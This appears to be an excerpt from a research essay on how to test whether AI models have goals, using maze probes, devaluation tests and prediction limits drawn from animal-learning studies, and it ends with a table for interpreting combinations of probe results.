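A model that predicts what a goal-seeker will do next can produce the same actions as the goal-seeker. If all the recordings it learns from come from people who want to reach G, a perfect imitator will head for G too, and by Dennett's standard it has the same goal for as long as its actions match theirs.

Imitating people and choosing actions for their effects lead to different behavior when the people in the recordings make mistakes. An imitator copies mistakes as readily as good choices, just as a return-conditioned model takes a bad bet too often if the recorded agent usually took it. To test this, an experimenter could record people who all walk around an open door because they wrongly believe it is locked, and then tell the model that the door is open. A pure imitator would still walk around it, while a model that chooses actions for their effects would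 go through if that route was shorter.

A language model can imitate many people, depending on the prompt. If it seeks cheese when the prompt describes a hungry mouse and avoids cheese when the prompt describes a mouse that hates it, the preference seems to belong to the character. An experimenter can test this by keeping the maze the same and varying the character. A preference that persists across very different characters is more likely to reflect a goal of the model itself.

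### Goals that come from the request

A conditioned model raises a similar question because its goal comes from the user. Suppose a model must choose between two places, L and R. Half of the requests are for L and half for R, and the model always goes where the user asks. If a researcher assumes that the model's goal is always the same place, the predictions are no better than chance and the measured goal-directedness is 0. If the researcher assumes that the goal is to reach the requested place, the measured goal-directedness is the full 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues note that the goal-directedness of such agents shows fully only when the description of the goal includes the instruction.

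The score fits two descriptions of the model. It may have a single lasting goal, to satisfy requests, or it may have no goal of its own and carry out the user's. A choice that affects future requests might distinguish the two. Suppose that two equally long routes lead to the requested place, and the model has learned that an easy request will follow if it takes one route and an impossible request if it takes the other. A model with a lasting goal to satisfy requests should prefer the route followed by the easy request, while a model that pursues only the current request has no reason to prefer either.

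Actions that don't serve the requested task are also evidence. In Arghal and colleagues' grid, the language model sometimes collected a useless key on the way to its goal. The model may have a weak goal of its own, or it may be acting out of habit. A devaluation test could help separate the two. If the model still collects the key after learning that keys now reduce its score, habit becomes more likely.

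### How precisely behavior can identify a goal

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively, partly because observers can describe any goal in more or less detail. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just relief from hunger, and all of these goals predict the same run. Observers can always add another condition to the description, so behavior never rules out all the candidate goals but one.

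They also consider mazes in which the mouse's actions make no difference, either because there is no cheese or because a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it goes. Moving at random is then as good as any strategy. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives a score of 0 when a system cannot affect the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard object that 0 is also the highest score available in the maze without cheese, so every behavior counts as equally goal-directed. But a score of 0 can mean that there is no evidence, and MacDermott and colleagues say that a lack of evidence does not necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness. Experimenters can avoid the problem by scoring only trials in which the system's choice affects the outcome.

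Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that these measures describe how well a researcher's model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. They recommend observing how goal-directed behavior emerges in realistic simulations with several agents. Their examples show that a goal attribution depends on the alternatives the researcher considers, but not that all attributions are equally good. If the cheese moves and the mouse still runs to the empty corner, observers can agree that it wasn't following the cheese, even if they would describe a desire for cheese differently. Each probe can rule out some explanations, even if no series of probes leaves only one.

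The problem becomes harder with several agents. Rajcic and Søgaard describe two mice competing for the same cheese. A mouse that moves away from the cheese may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell, and to tell which, the other mouse has to reason about its rival's reasoning. The calculations quickly become too large to carry out. Results from a single-agent maze may therefore not apply when agents respond to each other.

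Knowing the goal would still not be enough to predict what an agent will do somewhere new. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume an agent that always chooses what it believes is best and has correct beliefs about the effects of its actions in training. In their example, an AI chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also affects. The AI then has to treat patients whose blood pressure a second drug holds at a fixed level. Two sets of beliefs fit all the training data equally well but give different chances of success for these new patients:

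| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First set of beliefs | 20% | 80% |
| Second set of beliefs | 80% | 40% |

An AI with the first set of beliefs would choose treatment 1, and one with the second set would choose treatment 0. An observer can conclude from the training data only that the AI's estimate of treatment 1's advantage lies between −40 and +80 percentage points.

The range grows if the observer is also unsure of the goal. If the AI pursues a substitute that agrees with the recorded outcome at least 90% of the time when that outcome is good, the range is −64 to +82 points. If the AI knows only that something about blood pressure has changed, and nobody knows how it changed, the observer cannot rule out either choice.

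Observing the agent in more environments can narrow the range, which is a reason to run several kinds of probe rather than repeat one. Bellot and colleagues' result also applies to failed probes. A model that takes the wrong passage after the maze changes may be pursuing the requested goal with a mistaken belief about the new layout.

### What a failed probe shows

Most people in the virtual sunburst mazes missed the shortcut, but they could point toward the goal, and nobody would conclude that they had no goals. A subject can also fail a probe because the experimenter changed the wrong thing. Heyes and Dickinson give the example of a rat that has learned to work for sugar solution while hungry. A researcher might make the rat thirsty instead, expecting it to want the solution more or less than before, and conclude that it was not acting on a desire if its behavior stayed the same. But switching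 from hunger to thirst changes such behavior only if the rat has previously consumed sugar solution and food pellets while thirsty. Until then, it has had no chance to learn what they are worth to it in that state.

In other cases, animals respond to a new need at once. Dolan and Dayan describe thirsty animals that learned to press a lever for water or salty water. When the experimenters later deprived them of salt, those trained with salty water pressed more than those trained with water, even though the lever no longer delivered anything. An experimenter therefore can't assume that a change in need affects every outcome the same way.

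Heyes and Dickinson also warn against being too reluctant to give up the explanation that an animal has a goal. A researcher can explain any failure by proposing another hidden belief or desire, and with enough of these additions could attribute goals to a sunflower that turns toward the light. They accept that no single experiment is decisive, but insist that researchers specify conditions under which they would give up the explanation. For a model, an experimenter could decide beforehand that repeated failure counts against flexible goal pursuit if the model can report the change correctly, shows the necessary skills in separate tests, and is able to find the better route. Everitt and colleagues' method of predicting a combined score from separate skills can help check the last two conditions.

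### Interpreting combinations of results

The table applies to experiments in which the experimenter has scored first choices, except where it refers to later attempts, and has checked that the model's input contains the necessary information.

| Pattern | What it supports | What it leaves open | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches trained goals but fails on new pairs of familiar starts and goals | Trajectory reuse | Whether the model cannot join routes or cannot carry out one part of the route | Start it partway, where a recording covers the rest |
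| Reaches moved goals but fails when actions change their effects | Stored knowledge of routes, such as a successor representation or an enlarged lookup table | Whether the model understood the change | Ask what each action now does, then repeat the probe |
| Responds to a changed reward but not to a changed connection | A successor representation | Whether it is a planner that learns slowly about connections | Give it more practice with the changed connection, which should help a planner |
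| Finds a detour only after trying other routes | A rule such as "if an action fails, try another" | Whether it would plan if it saw the block sooner | Make the block visible from the junction |
| Chooses correctly after moved goals, blocks and changed effects | Choosing actions for their effects, as Kenton and colleagues' definition requires | Whether it plans or recalls answers prepared in training | Combine several changes that training did not include |
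| Also stops pursuing an outcome that has lost its value | Both of Dickinson's criteria | Whether the goal comes from the model or the request | Keep the maze the same and vary the request and the described character |
| Keeps pursuing an outcome after devaluation | A habit | Whether the outcome really lost its value for the model | Offer the outcome directly, beside an alternative |
| Skillfully reaches something other than the intended goal | Pursuit of a substitute goal or a cue | Which feature attracts it | Separate the possible features one at a time |
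| Fails although it has each of the necessary skills | A habit, a competing goal or unused ability | Which of these is responsible | Test an identical copy that has had little practice on the usual route |
| Fails and lacks one of the necessary skills | A lack of ability | Whether it has the goal | Use an easier maze that does not require the missing skill |
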